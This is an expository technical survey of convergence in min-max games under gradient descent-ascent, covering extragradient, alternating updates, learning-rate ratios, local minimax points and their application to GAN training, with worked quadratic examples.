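These rates assume exact gradients. When the players estimate their gradients from random samples, as in most machine learning, extragradient and optimistic methods can fail to converge even in simple convex-concave games. Earlier remedies required ever larger samples or periodic recomputation of a reference gradient. Sohrabi and colleagues obtain last-iterate convergence with one sample per step. Their variant moves part of the way back to the starting point, then takes a gradient step from there. The guarantee is much weaker than with exact gradients,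 since |v| falls only like T^(-1/4).

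## A convex-concave game with strong coupling, where the equilibrium attracts slowly

In the product game, neither player's loss has any curvature of its own. Adding some for each player gives

f(x, y) = ½x² + 10xy − ½y²,

where x again minimises and y maximises. The origin is still the only stationary point, but now it is a differential Nash equilibrium, because f curves upwards in x and downwards in y. It is also an LSSP, and simultaneous gradient descent converges to it if the steps are short enough. But convergence is slow. At the best step size the players need about 139 steps to halve their distance from the origin, whereas without the term 10xy a single step would take them all the way.

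### Why these equilibria attract

In any two-player zero-sum game, let Q be the Hessian of f in x, R the negative of its Hessian in y, and B the matrix of mixed derivatives. The game Jacobian is J = [[Q, B], [−Bᵀ, R]]. The cross terms xᵀBy and −yᵀBᵀx cancel in zᵀJz, so the symmetric part of J contains only Q and R. For an eigenvector z = (x, y) of length 1 with eigenvalue λ, this gives

Re(λ) = x\*Qx + y\*Ry,

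where the star again denotes the conjugate transpose. At a differential Nash equilibrium Q and R are positive definite, so every real part is positive. This proves the theorem of Mazumdar and colleagues that such an equilibrium is always an LSSP. The formula also shows that the real part of each eigenvalue is a weighted average of the players' curvatures. Strong coupling can produce large imaginary parts, but it can't push a real part below the smallest curvature.

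The result holds even if the players learn at different rates. If y learns τ times as fast as x, the lower row of J is multiplied by τ. *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics* (An and Lu, 2025) replaces x by √τ·x, which turns the matrix into [[Q, √τB], [−√τBᵀ, τR]]. The cross terms cancel again, so the equilibrium attracts the gradient dynamics at every ratio τ.

With three players the theorem fails, even if the losses add up to zero. Take f₁ = ½x² + 2xy − ½w², f₂ = ½y² + 2xy and f₃ = −f₁ − f₂, where the players choose x, y and w respectively. At the origin, each player's loss has curvature 1 in that player's own variable, but J has eigenvalues 3, 1 and −1, so the origin is a strict saddle. The negative eigenvalue is possible because the third player's loss offsets the 2xy terms in the sum, so they don't have to cancel in the interaction between the first two players.

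### Where the 139 steps come from

In the game with the term 10xy, v = (x + 10y, y − 10x) and J = [[1, 10], [−10, 1]], with eigenvalues 1 ± 10i. By the step-size condition, η must stay below 2/101, or about 0.0198. One step multiplies the squared distance to the origin by

1 − 2η + 101η².

The term −2η is the curvature's pull toward the origin, and 101η² is the overshoot, which comes almost entirely from the coupling. The best step size is 1/101, where the overshoot cancels half of the pull. Each step then multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 100/101, and the distance by about 0.995. Each step also turns the players by 5.7 degrees around the origin, so they make a little more than two full turns while halving their distance from it.

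If b replaces the 10 in the coupling term, halving the distance takes about 1.39b² steps when b is large. But the gradient dynamics shrink the distance like e^(−t) for every b, so the slowness comes from the finite steps. The players circle faster as the coupling grows, and they need shorter steps to follow the curve.

This is why Mescheder and colleagues, in *The Numerics of GANs*, blame large imaginary parts for poor convergence. In the present sign convention, they write the step-size condition as

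η < 2 / (Re(λ)(1 + q²)), with q = |Im(λ)/Re(λ)|.

When a single function is minimised, q is zero. In the game above it is 10, and for large q each doubling cuts the permitted step to about a quarter. The same paper also describes a small GAN trained on points from eight clusters arranged in a circle. Most eigenvalues near the equilibrium were very close to the imaginary axis, and with simultaneous updates the generator kept jumping between the clusters.

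Their remedy, consensus optimisation, adds the penalty ½γ|v|² to every player's loss, with γ > 0. At a stationary point this adds γJᵀJ to the Jacobian. In the game above JᵀJ is 101 times the identity matrix, so with γ = 0.1 the eigenvalues become 11.1 ± 10i. With the best step size, each step now multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by 0.67 instead of 0.995, so the distance halves in fewer than two steps, although each step also requires derivatives of the gradients. The penalty cannot replace the original losses, because minimising ½|v|² alone can lead to unstable stationary points, and Mescheder and colleagues found that it worked badly in practice.

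### General rates for simultaneous descent and extragradient

Azizian and coauthors give general local rates in *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods*. Let ρ be the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue of the update's Jacobian at the stationary point. In the long run, the distance shrinks by a factor of about ρ per step. For simultaneous descent at an LSSP with the step size η = min Re(1/λ),

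ρ² ≤ 1 − min Re(1/λ) · min Re(λ),

where both minima run over all eigenvalues of J. The number min Re(λ) is the decay rate of the slowest component in continuous time, and min Re(1/λ) is half the largest step size at which the method converges. The bound is thus roughly one minus the usable step times the slowest decay. In the game above it equals 1 − 1/101, which is the exact value.

No other constant step size does much better, because for every η

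ρ² ≥ 1 − 4 min Re(1/λ) · min Re(λ).

A convergent step size η is at most 2·min Re(1/λ), and one step reduces the squared size of the slowest component by at most the fraction 2η·min Re(λ). Substituting the first bound into the second limits this fraction to 4·min Re(λ)·min Re(1/λ), which explains the factor of 4.

For extragradient with η = 1/(4 max|λ|), the bound is

ρ² ≤ 1 − ¼ · (min Re(λ)/max|λ| + (1/16) · min|λ|²/max|λ|²).

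The first term measures the slowest decay relative to the largest eigenvalue, without the square that makes simultaneous descent slow. The second comes from the look-ahead and remains positive when all real parts are zero, as in the product game. The fractions ¼ and 1/16 follow from the choice of step size and some rounding, so they are conservative. For the game above, the bound guarantees that the distance halves in about 34 steps. It actually halves in 12 steps at that step size, and in just over two at η = 0.08, which is four times the largest step size at which simultaneous descent converges. Azizian and coauthors also prove that adding more look-ahead steps can't improve the worst-case rate by much.

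Zhang's (2021) lecture slides, *Differentiable Games*, use the same game to illustrate how slowly simultaneous descent can converge. Suppose zᵀJz is at least μ|z|² and J lengthens no vector by more than a factor of L. The worst eigenvalue these bounds permit is μ + i√(L² − μ²), which equals 1 + 10i when μ = 1 and L = √101. Simultaneous descent needs a number of steps proportional to κ², where κ = L/μ is the condition number, while gradient descent on a single function needs only a number proportional to κ.

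### Curvature for one player can be enough

If the two players' curvatures are a and c and the coupling is b, so that f = ½ax² + bxy − ½cy², the eigenvalues are

½(a + c) ± √(¼(a − c)² − b²).

Once b exceeds ½|a − c|, the square root in the eigenvalue formula is imaginary, and both eigenvalues have real part equal to the average of the two curvatures. Without coupling, the eigenvalues would be a and c, and the smaller would set the convergence rate. Coupling therefore speeds up the slower player in continuous time, but it also requires shorter steps in gradient descent.

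The maximising player has no curvature in f = ½x² + bxy. For b above ½, both eigenvalues have real part ½ and the origin is an LSSP. For smaller positive b, the eigenvalues are real and still positive, but the smaller one is about b² when b is close to zero. The origin is a Nash equilibrium but not a differential one, since y can't affect f when x is zero.

The squared distance to the origin changes at the rate −2x², so it stands still for an instant whenever x is zero. But the coupling keeps turning y-displacement into x-displacement, which the curvature then reduces. Over a fast turn x² is on average half of the squared distance, which explains the rate of ½. A slightly tilted measure of distance falls all the time. With V = ½(x² + y²) + εxy,

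dV/dt = −(1 − εb)x² − εxy − εby²,

which is negative everywhere except at the origin if ε is positive and small enough. An and Lu build a tilted function of this kind for quadratic games with many parameters, a technique called hypocoercivity that comes from the study of gases. Under conditions that include a non-degenerate coupling, their bound on τ|x|² + |y|² decays at a rate proportional to the smaller of 1 and τ. A very fast maximising player doesn't improve this rate, but it does require step sizes of order 1/τ, so they recommend a ratio of order 1.

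With finite steps, the one-sided game converges more slowly than the original. For b = 10, the best step size is 1/200 and halving the distance takes about 554 steps. This is about four times as many as in the original game, because the average curvature is half as large and the number of steps is roughly inversely proportional to its square. Azizian and coauthors extend this to many dimensions when the coupling is strong and the Hessians commute with each other and with the coupling. Their bound depends on the sum of the two players' smallest curvatures, so it remains useful when one of them is zero.

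### What partial curvature guarantees

*Local Convergence of Gradient Methods for Min-Max Games*, by Guillaume Wang and Lénaïc Chizat, drops the assumption that the matrices commute. It considers a local Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game where J is invertible. Q and R are positive semidefinite there, so by the formula for Re(λ), the eigenvalues of J have non-negative real parts. J is the sum of a curvature part S, with blocks Q and R, and an antisymmetric coupling part A. If an eigenvalue of J has real part zero, its eigenvector z satisfies z\*Sz = 0. Since S is positive semidefinite, Sz = 0, so Jz = Az and z is also an eigenvector of A. Conversely, if an eigenvector z of A satisfies Sz = 0, it is an eigenvector of J with the same eigenvalue, which has real part zero because A is antisymmetric. The equilibrium is therefore an LSSP exactly when no eigenvector of A lies in the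 kernel of S, which contains the directions without curvature.

If the game has only coupling, each pair of complex eigenvectors of A corresponds to a plane in which the players circle forever. The condition requires some curvature in every such plane.

Wang and Chizat show that this condition holds "generically" once S is not zero. For a fixed S, the coupling matrices B that satisfy it form an open and dense set. This means that if B satisfies the condition, it still does after any small enough change, and if B doesn't, an arbitrarily small change can make it do so. If B is random with a probability density and independent of S, the condition holds with probability 1.

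Several kinds of game remain excluded:

- Games without any curvature, such as the product game, fail for every B.
- Exact alignment can isolate a pair of parameters. In f = ½x₁² + x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, the first pair converges to zero, but x₂ and y₂ play a separate product game and circle forever.
- J may fail to be invertible for every B when one player has more parameters than the other. If x is one number, y is a pair of numbers and f = ½x² + x(p₁y₁ + p₂y₂), then y never moves in the direction perpendicular to (p₁, p₂). In general, the player with more parameters needs curvature in at least as many directions as it has extra parameters.
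- In general-sum games S can have negative eigenvalues even at a Nash equilibrium, so the argument doesn't apply.

Even where the theorem applies, convergence can be very slow. Suppose both players have n parameters, the coupling dominates the curvature, and the singular values σⱼ of B are positive and distinct, with singular vectors uⱼ and vⱼ. To leading order, the smallest real part is

½ · min over j of (uⱼᵀQuⱼ + vⱼᵀRvⱼ).

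Each singular value is the speed of rotation in one plane, and the expression in brackets is twice the average curvature in that plane. This average can be very small. Suppose we change the second example in the list to f = ½x₁² + 10x₁y₁ + 20x₂y₂ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁. The last two terms connect the pairs, so the origin is now an LSSP. But one plane has very little curvature, and its eigenvalues have real part about 0.005, compared with 0.495 for the other plane. In continuous time, the slow component takes about 143 units of time to halve.

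If the singular vectors point in random directions and the curvature is spread over many directions, the rate is typically proportional to the average eigenvalue of S, whereas in minimisation the smallest eigenvalue determines it. With only r curved directions, convergence is slower. Wang and Chizat prove a lower estimate for the expected rate that falls like n^(−1−2/r), and their simulations agree with it. For a single curved direction the estimate falls like n⁻³, so a hundred parameters per player reduce the rate by a factor of about a million.

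They apply the result to games in which each player randomises over a few points on a circle. If the algorithm adjusts only the probabilities, the game has no curvature. If it also moves the points, the game gains curvature, and extragradient's local rate becomes proportional to η instead of η². This happened for every random payoff function they tried, although they also constructed payoffs that violate the condition.

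### Taking turns

Alternating updates avoid most of the slowness at no extra cost. In the game ½x² + 10xy − ½y², one round in which y responds to the new x multiplies (x, y) by the matrix

[[1 − η, −10η], [10η(1 − η), 1 − η − 100η²]].

The determinant for alternating updates is exactly (1 − η)², as it would be without coupling, whereas for simultaneous updates it is (1 − η)² + 100η². When the two eigenvalues are complex conjugates, the determinant equals the squared absolute value of each. This is the case for alternating updates when η is below about 0.181, so the distance then shrinks in the long run by a factor of 1 − η per round. The best factor is about 0.819, exactly what gradient descent achieves on a single function whose curvatures range from 1 to √101.

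*Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves this kind of improvement for games with many parameters. When both players have curvature, the number of steps needed near the equilibrium is proportional to κ for alternating updates and κ² for simultaneous updates. The paper proves a similar advantage when only one player has curvature and the coupling matrix is non-singular.

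The table compares three methods. The second column gives the leading terms of Wang and Chizat's expansions for weak curvature and small steps, where s is the average curvature in a plane and σ is the speed of rotation. The last two columns give the number of steps needed, in the long run, to halve the distance to the equilibrium at the best constant step size.

| Method | Squared factor per step | ½x² + 10xy − ½y² | ½x² + 10xy |
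|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 − 2ηs + η²σ² | 139 | 554 |
| Alternating | 1 − 2ηs | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Extragradient | 1 − 2ηs − η²σ² | 2.2 | 3.1 |

An extragradient step needs twice as many gradients, so in terms of computation it is about level with alternating updates here.

Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, separate the effects of coupling and curvature. Let κₓ and κ_y be the ratios of largest to smallest curvature for the two players, and let κ_xy be the largest coupling divided by the geometric mean of the two smallest curvatures. For simultaneous updates, the worst-case number of steps grows in proportion to κₓ + κ_y + κ_xy², and no choice of constant step sizes improves on this. In the game above, the three numbers are 1, 1 and 10, so the coupling term contributes 100 of the total of 102. For alternating updates, they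 prove a bound of order κₓ + κ_y + κ_xy(√κₓ + √κ_y), which holds from any starting point. This bound is weaker than the local result of Zhang and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues suspect that convergence in some non-quadratic games really is slower than the local rate.

They also ran the methods on random quadratic games with 100 parameters per player. In one setting, simultaneous updates needed about 104,000 gradient computations and alternating updates needed 568. In another, with the largest coupling twice as strong, they needed about 417,000 and 777. Alternating updates also did better in GAN training, where the theory doesn't apply because the losses are not convex-concave. On images of bedrooms, the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, was 131 with simultaneous updates and 9 with alternating ones.

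Momentum adds a multiple m of the previous move to each step. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025) uses the split into S and A to show that, for small steps and weak curvature, alternating updates with momentum converge faster near an equilibrium than simultaneous ones. A negative m can help because it damps the rotation, but with simultaneous updates it still needs on the order of κ^1.5 steps in the worst case. *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* (Shugart, Wang and Altschuler, 2026) proves that alternating updates with m = −½ and η = 1/(5L) need only on the order of κ steps, the best possible for methods that use only gradients. The same settings also make the players converge in the product game, where alternating updates without momentum circle forever.

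## A zero-sum game that settles where one player is at the wrong extremum

Every differential Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is an LSSP, but the converse is false. Simultaneous gradient descent can settle at a point where one player would do better by moving in either direction. Quadratic games with one number per player are enough to show this. Let

f(x, y) = ½ax² + bxy + ½cy²,

where x minimises and y maximises. Mazumdar and colleagues take their counterexamples from games of this form. The game vector field is v = (ax + by, −bx − cy), so J = [[a, b], [−b, −c]] everywhere. Its two eigenvalues have the sum a − c and the product b² − ac. Two real numbers are both positive exactly when their sum and product are, and a complex pair always has a positive product and a real part equal to half its sum. The origin is therefore an LSSP exactly when

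a > c and b² > ac.

Neither condition requires a to be positive or c to be negative. A positive a would put x at a minimum of its own loss, and a negative c would put y at a maximum of the function it maximises. From here on, b is 2, and a and c take three pairs of values.

With (a, c) = (−1, −2), the function is f = −½x² + 2xy − y². If y stays at 0, the loss of x is −½x², which has its maximum at the origin. The origin still attracts, because the eigenvalues, about 0.5 ± 1.32i, have positive real parts.

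With (a, c) = (2, 1), the function is f = x² + 2xy + ½y², and y is now the player at the wrong extremum. When x is fixed at 0, f = ½y², so y = 0 minimises the function that this player is trying to maximise. The eigenvalues are the same as before, so the origin is again attracting.

With (a, c) = (−3, −1), the function is f = −(3/2)x² + 2xy − ½y². Both eigenvalues are −1, so the origin repels in every direction.

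The (2, 1) game shows how a player can end up at its worst point. The players start at (0, 1) with step size 0.25. The gradient of f in y is 2x + y, which at first pushes y away from 0, so y rises to 1.25 and then to 1.31. Meanwhile x, whose best reply to y is −y, falls to −0.5 and then to −0.88. By then 2x + y is negative, so y starts to fall, and two steps later it is below 1. The players spiral in, taking about ten steps to halve their distance from the origin. If x always replied at once with −y, the gradient in y would be −y, which points back to 0.

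### Solutions when x moves first

A Nash equilibrium treats the players as choosing at the same time. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, object that in the main machine learning applications, one player moves first. In adversarial training, the first player picks a classifier, and the second picks the noise that damages it most. In a GAN, the first player picks a generator, and the second picks a discriminator to tell the generator's output from real data. The order of play matters in general, though not when f is convex-concave.

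Suppose that x moves first in the (−1, −2) game. If x moves from 0 to 0.1 while y stays at 0, f falls by 0.005. But y's best reply is to move to 0.1 as well, which puts f 0.005 above its value at the origin. For any x, the best reply is y = x, which makes f equal to ½x², so x does best by staying at 0, even though that is its worst position when y is fixed at 0. The same holds in the (−3, −1) game, where the best reply is y = 2x and f again becomes ½x².

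The (2, 1) game has no such defence, because for any x, player y can make f arbitrarily large, so the game in which x moves first has no solution. But the origin does solve the game in which y moves first. In that game x replies with −y, so f becomes −½y², which is largest at y = 0.

Jin and colleagues turn this idea into a local definition. A point (x\*, y\*) is a local minimax point if y\* is a local maximum of f(x\*, y) and if, for every small enough ε, x\* is a local minimum of the function

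g(x) = the largest value of f(x, y) over all y within ε of y\*.

Restricting replies to within ε keeps the definition local. Every local Nash equilibrium satisfies the definition. Jin and colleagues trace a similar but not fully local notion to a 1974 paper by Yuri Evtushenko.

One can check a strict version of the local minimax condition with derivatives. Let Q again be the Hessian of f in x, R the negative of its Hessian in y, and B the matrix of mixed derivatives. If R is positive definite, the best local reply to a small displacement x is R⁻¹Bᵀx to first order. After this reply, f has the Hessian Q + BR⁻¹Bᵀ in x. A strict local minimax point is a stationary point at which both R and Q + BR⁻¹Bᵀ are positive definite. Since BR⁻¹Bᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, every differential Nash equilibrium is a strict local minimax point. With one number per player, the conditions are c < 0 and a −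 b²/c > 0. The second expression equals 1 in both the (−1, −2) and (−3, −1) games.

If y moves first, the corresponding solution is a strict local maximin point, which is a stationary point where Q and R + BᵀQ⁻¹B are both positive definite. The origin of the (2, 1) game is such a point.

### Unequal learning rates

The (−3, −1) game shows that simultaneous descent with equal learning rates can miss a strict local minimax point. The remedy is to let y learn faster. Let τ be the time-scale ratio, the learning rate of y divided by that of x. The lower row of J is then multiplied by τ, the eigenvalues have the sum a − τc and the product τ(b² − ac), and the origin is an LSSP exactly when

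a > τc and b² > ac.

The table gives the result for each of the three games. Its second and third columns show whether each player's variable is at a minimum or a maximum of f when the other player's variable is fixed.

| (a, c) | x sits at a | y sits at a | Strict local minimax point | Attracts when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | maximum | maximum | yes | τ > ½ |
| (2, 1) | minimum | minimum | no | τ < 2 |
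| (−3, −1) | maximum | maximum | yes | τ > 3 |

When y learns quickly, it stays close to its best reply to x, so x effectively descends the function it should minimise if it moved first. When y learns slowly, x has time to reply, which favours solutions of the game in which y moves first. In the (2, 1) game, the origin repels the players if y learns more than twice as fast as x, so they no longer settle where y is at a minimum.

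When each player controls one number, every LSSP is a local solution under at least one order of play, whatever τ is. If c is negative, b² > ac is equivalent to a − b²/c > 0, so the point is a strict local minimax point. If c is zero or positive, a > τc implies that a is positive, and the point is a strict local maximin point.

With more numbers this is no longer true. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, give a family of games that, at one setting, puts the two attracting games side by side:

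f = x₁² + 2x₁y₁ + ½y₁² − ½x₂² + 2x₂y₂ − y₂².

Each pair keeps its own eigenvalues, so the origin attracts for every τ between ½ and 2. The origin is neither a local minimax point, because y₁ is at a minimum, nor a local maximin point, because x₂ is at a maximum. Fiez and Ratliff also build a polynomial game with such a point at the origin and two differential Nash equilibria elsewhere. (They say that the origin attracts for all τ between 0 and 2, but by their formula for the eigenvalues τ must also exceed ½.) From the same starting point, the players converged to the origin with τ = 0.75, eventually circled it with τ = 2, and went to a Nash equilibrium with τ = 5 and τ = 12.

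### The limit of a very fast maximiser

Jin and colleagues prove that this remedy works in general, with one borderline exception. Every strict local minimax point attracts the gradient dynamics for all sufficiently large τ. Conversely, a stationary point that attracts them for arbitrarily large τ is a strict local minimax point, unless the Hessian of f in y is singular there. The theorem only requires f to be twice differentiable.

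The eigenvalues show why. If J has the eigenvector (u, w) with eigenvalue λ when y learns τ times as fast, then its lower row gives w = (R − (λ/τ)I)⁻¹Bᵀu, and substituting this into the upper row gives

λu = (Q + B(R − (λ/τ)I)⁻¹Bᵀ)u.

As τ grows, some eigenvalues approach those of Q + BR⁻¹Bᵀ, and the rest grow like τ times the eigenvalues of R. For large enough τ, all the eigenvalues have positive real parts exactly when both matrices are positive definite, which is the definition of a strict local minimax point. Fiez and Ratliff point out that this splitting has long been known in control theory for systems with a fast part and a slow part.

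The exception for a singular Hessian is necessary. In the game f(x, y) = ½x² + 2xy + y⁴, the second derivative of f in y is 12y², which is zero at the origin. With a = 1 and c = 0, the origin attracts at every τ, yet the y player is at a strict minimum of the function it maximises. Replacing y⁴ with −y⁴ makes the origin a Nash equilibrium without changing J there, so no test based on J at the origin can distinguish the two games.

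Jin and colleagues also show that no single ratio τ works for all games. For any τ, if a = −τ − 1, c = −1 and b² > τ + 1, the origin is a strict local minimax point, but it repels because a − τc = −1.

### Finite ratios and what they cost

The way Jin and colleagues define the limit already implies that each strict local minimax point has a finite threshold, though Fiez and Ratliff present its existence as the question their paper settles. Fiez and Ratliff add a formula for the threshold. They prove that a stationary point where R and Q + BR⁻¹Bᵀ are invertible is a strict local minimax point if and only if there is a finite τ\* such that the point attracts for all τ above τ\*.

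The proof tracks the eigenvalues of J as τ varies. Stability can change only when an eigenvalue reaches the imaginary axis. Since J is real, that eigenvalue is either zero or one of a pair ±iω, so two eigenvalues (or one counted twice) add up to zero. The product of all sums of two eigenvalues, including each eigenvalue added to itself, is therefore zero whenever stability changes. This product is the determinant of a larger matrix built from J, and it is a polynomial in τ. Stability cannot change beyond its largest positive root, τ\*, so by the limit described above, the point attracts for all τ > τ\*. If there is no positive root, the point attracts at every ratio.

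Finding τ\* means finding the largest positive real eigenvalue of a matrix with one row for each pair of an x-parameter and a y-parameter. In the quadratic games above, this matrix is the single number a/c, which gives the thresholds ½ and 3. For two networks with a million parameters each, the matrix would have a trillion rows, and its entries depend on the Hessians at a point not yet found. In practice, one therefore has to choose the ratio by trial and error.

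According to a companion theorem, any point that attracts at equal learning rates but is not a strict local minimax point stops attracting once the ratio of the learning rates exceeds some finite value. The proof assumes that the Hessian in y is invertible, but the theorem's statement omits this condition. The theorem is false without it, and the game ½x² + 2xy + y⁴ is a counterexample.

A large ratio forces x to take short steps. The largest eigenvalues grow in proportion to τ, so the step size η of x must shrink like 1/τ, while that of y, which is τη, stays about the same. In the (−3, −1) game, the ratio has a clear optimum:

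- At τ = 4, just above the threshold, the eigenvalues are 0.5 ± 1.94i. Even with the best η the players need about 21 steps to halve their distance from the origin.
- At τ = 9 both eigenvalues are 3, and with η = ⅓ the players land exactly on the origin in two steps.
- At τ = 100 the eigenvalues are about 96 and 1.04. The large one limits the step, the small one limits the progress, and halving the distance takes about 32 steps. From here on the number of steps grows in proportion to τ.

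Fiez and Ratliff also state an explicit convergence rate, but it accounts for only the eigenvalue that limits the step size. At τ = 100, with half the largest permitted η, the distance should be multiplied by at most 0.87 at each step according to their formula, but the true factor is 0.99.

The guarantee also holds for noisy gradients if the noise averages to zero and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. A fixed ratio above τ\* is then enough for local convergence. In earlier results of this type, the ratio grows without limit, which in practice tends to make the slower player stall.

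The learning-rate ratio τ also changes the basins of attraction. In another game from the same paper, the players start at (−10, −2). With equal learning rates, they go to a differential Nash equilibrium near (10.6, −9.0). With τ = 2, 5 or 20, they go to a strict local minimax point near (−11, −11), which is much closer to the start. The eigenvalues at that point are purely imaginary when τ = 1. None of the theorems rules out endless cycles.

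Practitioners used unequal rates in GANs for years before this theory, often by updating the discriminator several times per generator update. Fiez and Ratliff tested the ratio on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals) and CelebA (celebrities' faces), both at 32 by 32 pixels. They fixed the generator's initial learning rate and varied the discriminator's. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better, averaged over three runs of 300,000 updates. The generator's weights were a running average over training.

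| τ | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.40 | 5.72 |
| 2 | 18.50 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 17.72 | 4.95 |
| 8 | 18.45 | 5.21 |

As in the (−3, −1) game, a moderate ratio did best. But these runs don't test the theorems directly. The generator's loss made the game non-zero-sum, the optimiser (RMSprop) rescaled every gradient, and the scores measured image quality, which doesn't show whether training ended at a minimax point.

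### Are these points artefacts?

Mazumdar and colleagues call LSSPs that are not Nash equilibria "artifacts of the players' algorithms" and regard convergence to them as undesirable. At such a point, at least one player could lower its loss by changing only its own strategy, but it stays because its gradient is zero there. Jin and colleagues respond that many of these points are sensible solutions when one player moves first.

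The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of stationary point. Mazumdar and colleagues make their case with zero-sum games in which a and c are both positive, as in the (2, 1) game. In those games y is at a minimum, so letting x move first does not justify the point as a solution. Daskalakis and Panageas independently found a zero-sum example of the other kind, f = −⅛x² − ½y² + 0.6xy. Here x is at a maximum, but after y's best reply the function becomes 0.055x², so the origin is a strict local minimax point.

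If the application fixes the order of play, this settles most cases. Someone who trains a classifier against the worst possible noise wants a minimax point, even though the classifier could do better if the noise stayed the same. By the same standard, the point in the (2, 1) game is a failure because it hides that the noise could do unlimited damage.

Requiring a Nash equilibrium may also be too strict. None of the three quadratic games has one, because their only stationary point, the origin, is not a Nash equilibrium. Jin and colleagues give another example, sin(x + y), where the second derivatives in x and y are equal and nonzero at every stationary point, so one player is always at the wrong extremum. That game does have local minimax points, although they are not strict.

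The minimax notion also has weaknesses, and some games on bounded domains have no local minimax points. A global solution of the game in which x moves first need not be a stationary point either, so gradient methods may be unable to converge to it. In the game f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y, the best first move is x = 0, and y replies with π or −π. The gradient in x is nonzero at both points. Moving x in one direction lowers f if y stays fixed, but y then switches to the other reply.

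Even where the minimax reading applies, Mazumdar and colleagues are right that whether these points attract depends partly on the algorithm. In the quadratic games, suppose the origin is an LSSP at some ratio τ but not a Nash equilibrium, and that neither a nor c is zero. Then a and c have the same sign, and the origin stops attracting when τ crosses a/c. A differential Nash equilibrium attracts at every ratio. The term "artefact" best fits points like the origin of the four-parameter game, which attracts at equal learning rates but solves neither the game in which x moves first nor the one in which y does.

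### Algorithms that aim for one kind of point

Methods that cure cycling don't remove the unwanted points. Daskalakis and Panageas study optimistic descent-ascent, which replaces the look-ahead of extragradient by the previous gradient:

z_next = z − 2ηv(z) + ηv(z_previous).

They prove that a local Nash equilibrium, which they call a local min-max point, is a stable point of ordinary descent-ascent if J has no eigenvalue with real part zero there and η is small enough. They also prove that every stable point of ordinary descent-ascent is a stable point of the optimistic method if η is below 1/(2L), where L is a Lipschitz constant of the gradient of f.

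Both inclusions are strict, as the function −⅛x² − ½y² + 0.6xy shows for the first and the product game xy shows for the second. For small η, the optimistic method multiplies the component with eigenvalue λ by about 1 − ηλ + η²λ², just as extragradient does, so it has the same extra inward pull. This pull acts at bad points as well as good ones. In the game ½x² + ½y² + 4xy, another example from the same paper, the origin is a minimum in y. Ordinary descent-ascent has eigenvalues ±i√15 there and spirals out, but the optimistic method converges to the origin.

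This attraction can also help the optimistic method reach Nash equilibria. In a random polynomial game where each player controls five variables, built to have a Nash equilibrium at the origin, the optimistic method reached the equilibrium from 87% of 10,000 random starting points, compared with 79.3% for ordinary descent-ascent.

Other researchers designed algorithms to attract only one type of point. Jin and colleagues report that the Hessian-based methods of Leonard Adolphs and coauthors (2018) and of Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019) have exactly the differential Nash equilibria as their stable points. Fiez and Ratliff list two methods from 2020 whose stable points are exactly the strict local minimax points. In the (−1, −2) game, the Nash methods must repel the origin and the minimax methods must attract it.

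All four methods have to solve a system of linear equations at every step. In the minimax methods, this system comes up because the first mover needs to know how y will reply, and the reply R⁻¹Bᵀx contains the inverse of a matrix with as many rows as y has parameters. Fiez and Ratliff add that these systems can become degenerate during GAN training, which is their main argument for plain gradient steps with unequal rates.

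*Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, autumn 2026) gives a method that does not compute Hessians. It turns the game into the minimisation of a single function, so it cannot cycle. The y player looks for a better reply near its current position, with a penalty of ½p times the squared distance it moves, where p is a constant larger than L. The gain G from this reply is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the gradient in y vanishes. The method then minimises f + mG over x and y together, where m is a large constant. It takes on the order of 1/ε² gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, to make both players' gradients smaller than ε. This guarantee requires that the search stay in a bounded region and that a regularity condition hold. The condition holds if the Hessian in y is invertible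 wherever the gradient in y vanishes in that region.

The guarantee covers stationary points of every kind, and the quadratic games show which ones attract the method. If c is not zero,

f + mG = ½(a − b²/c)x² + ½(1/c + m/(p − c))(bx + cy)².

For large m the second coefficient is positive, so the origin is a strict minimum exactly when a − b²/c is positive. This holds for the (−1, −2) game. It also holds for the (−3, −1) game, where ordinary descent-ascent with equal learning rates moves away from the origin. It fails for the (2, 1) game but holds when (a, c) = (5, 1), where y is at a minimum and the origin is a strict saddle for ordinary descent-ascent. The method therefore reaches some minimax points that descent-ascent does not, but also some bad points that descent-ascent avoids.

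In *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity*, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) seek only local minimax points, including some that no learning-rate ratio can make attractive. In their example, f = −x² + 2xy, the maximizing player can always choose y = ½x and keep f at 0, so the origin is a local minimax point. But a is −2 and c is 0, so the origin is repelling at every τ. Extragradient methods with unequal rates can reach such points, but they may also stop where y is not at a local maximum. In 2023, Jiseok Chae and coauthors posed the open problem of finding a first-order method that converges only to local minimax points.

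The solution has two parts. First, y is pulled with strength s towards a slowly moving copy of itself. In the example, this gives y the curvature it lacks. If y moves fast, it settles at a displacement of 2x/s from its copy, which pushes x back with a force of 4x/s. This exceeds the outward force of 2x when s is below 2.

In the second part, which follows each gradient step, the algorithm tries a random point near y and accepts it only if f rises by more than a certain margin. This comparison can distinguish y⁴ from −y⁴, which derivatives up to second order at the origin cannot. The margin shrinks as the gradients do, so a real improvement eventually passes, while negligible ones near a good point fail. In the product game xy, the algorithm with this margin accepted no random moves and converged, but with a margin of zero it accepted about half of them and never settled.

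Hu and Simchi-Levi also tested a function that is approximately ½x² + xy + 50y⁴ near the origin. They started all methods close to the origin, where the function is at a minimum in y. Two extragradient methods and their own algorithm without the comparisons converged to the origin. With the comparisons, their algorithm moved away from the origin and approached a local minimax point.

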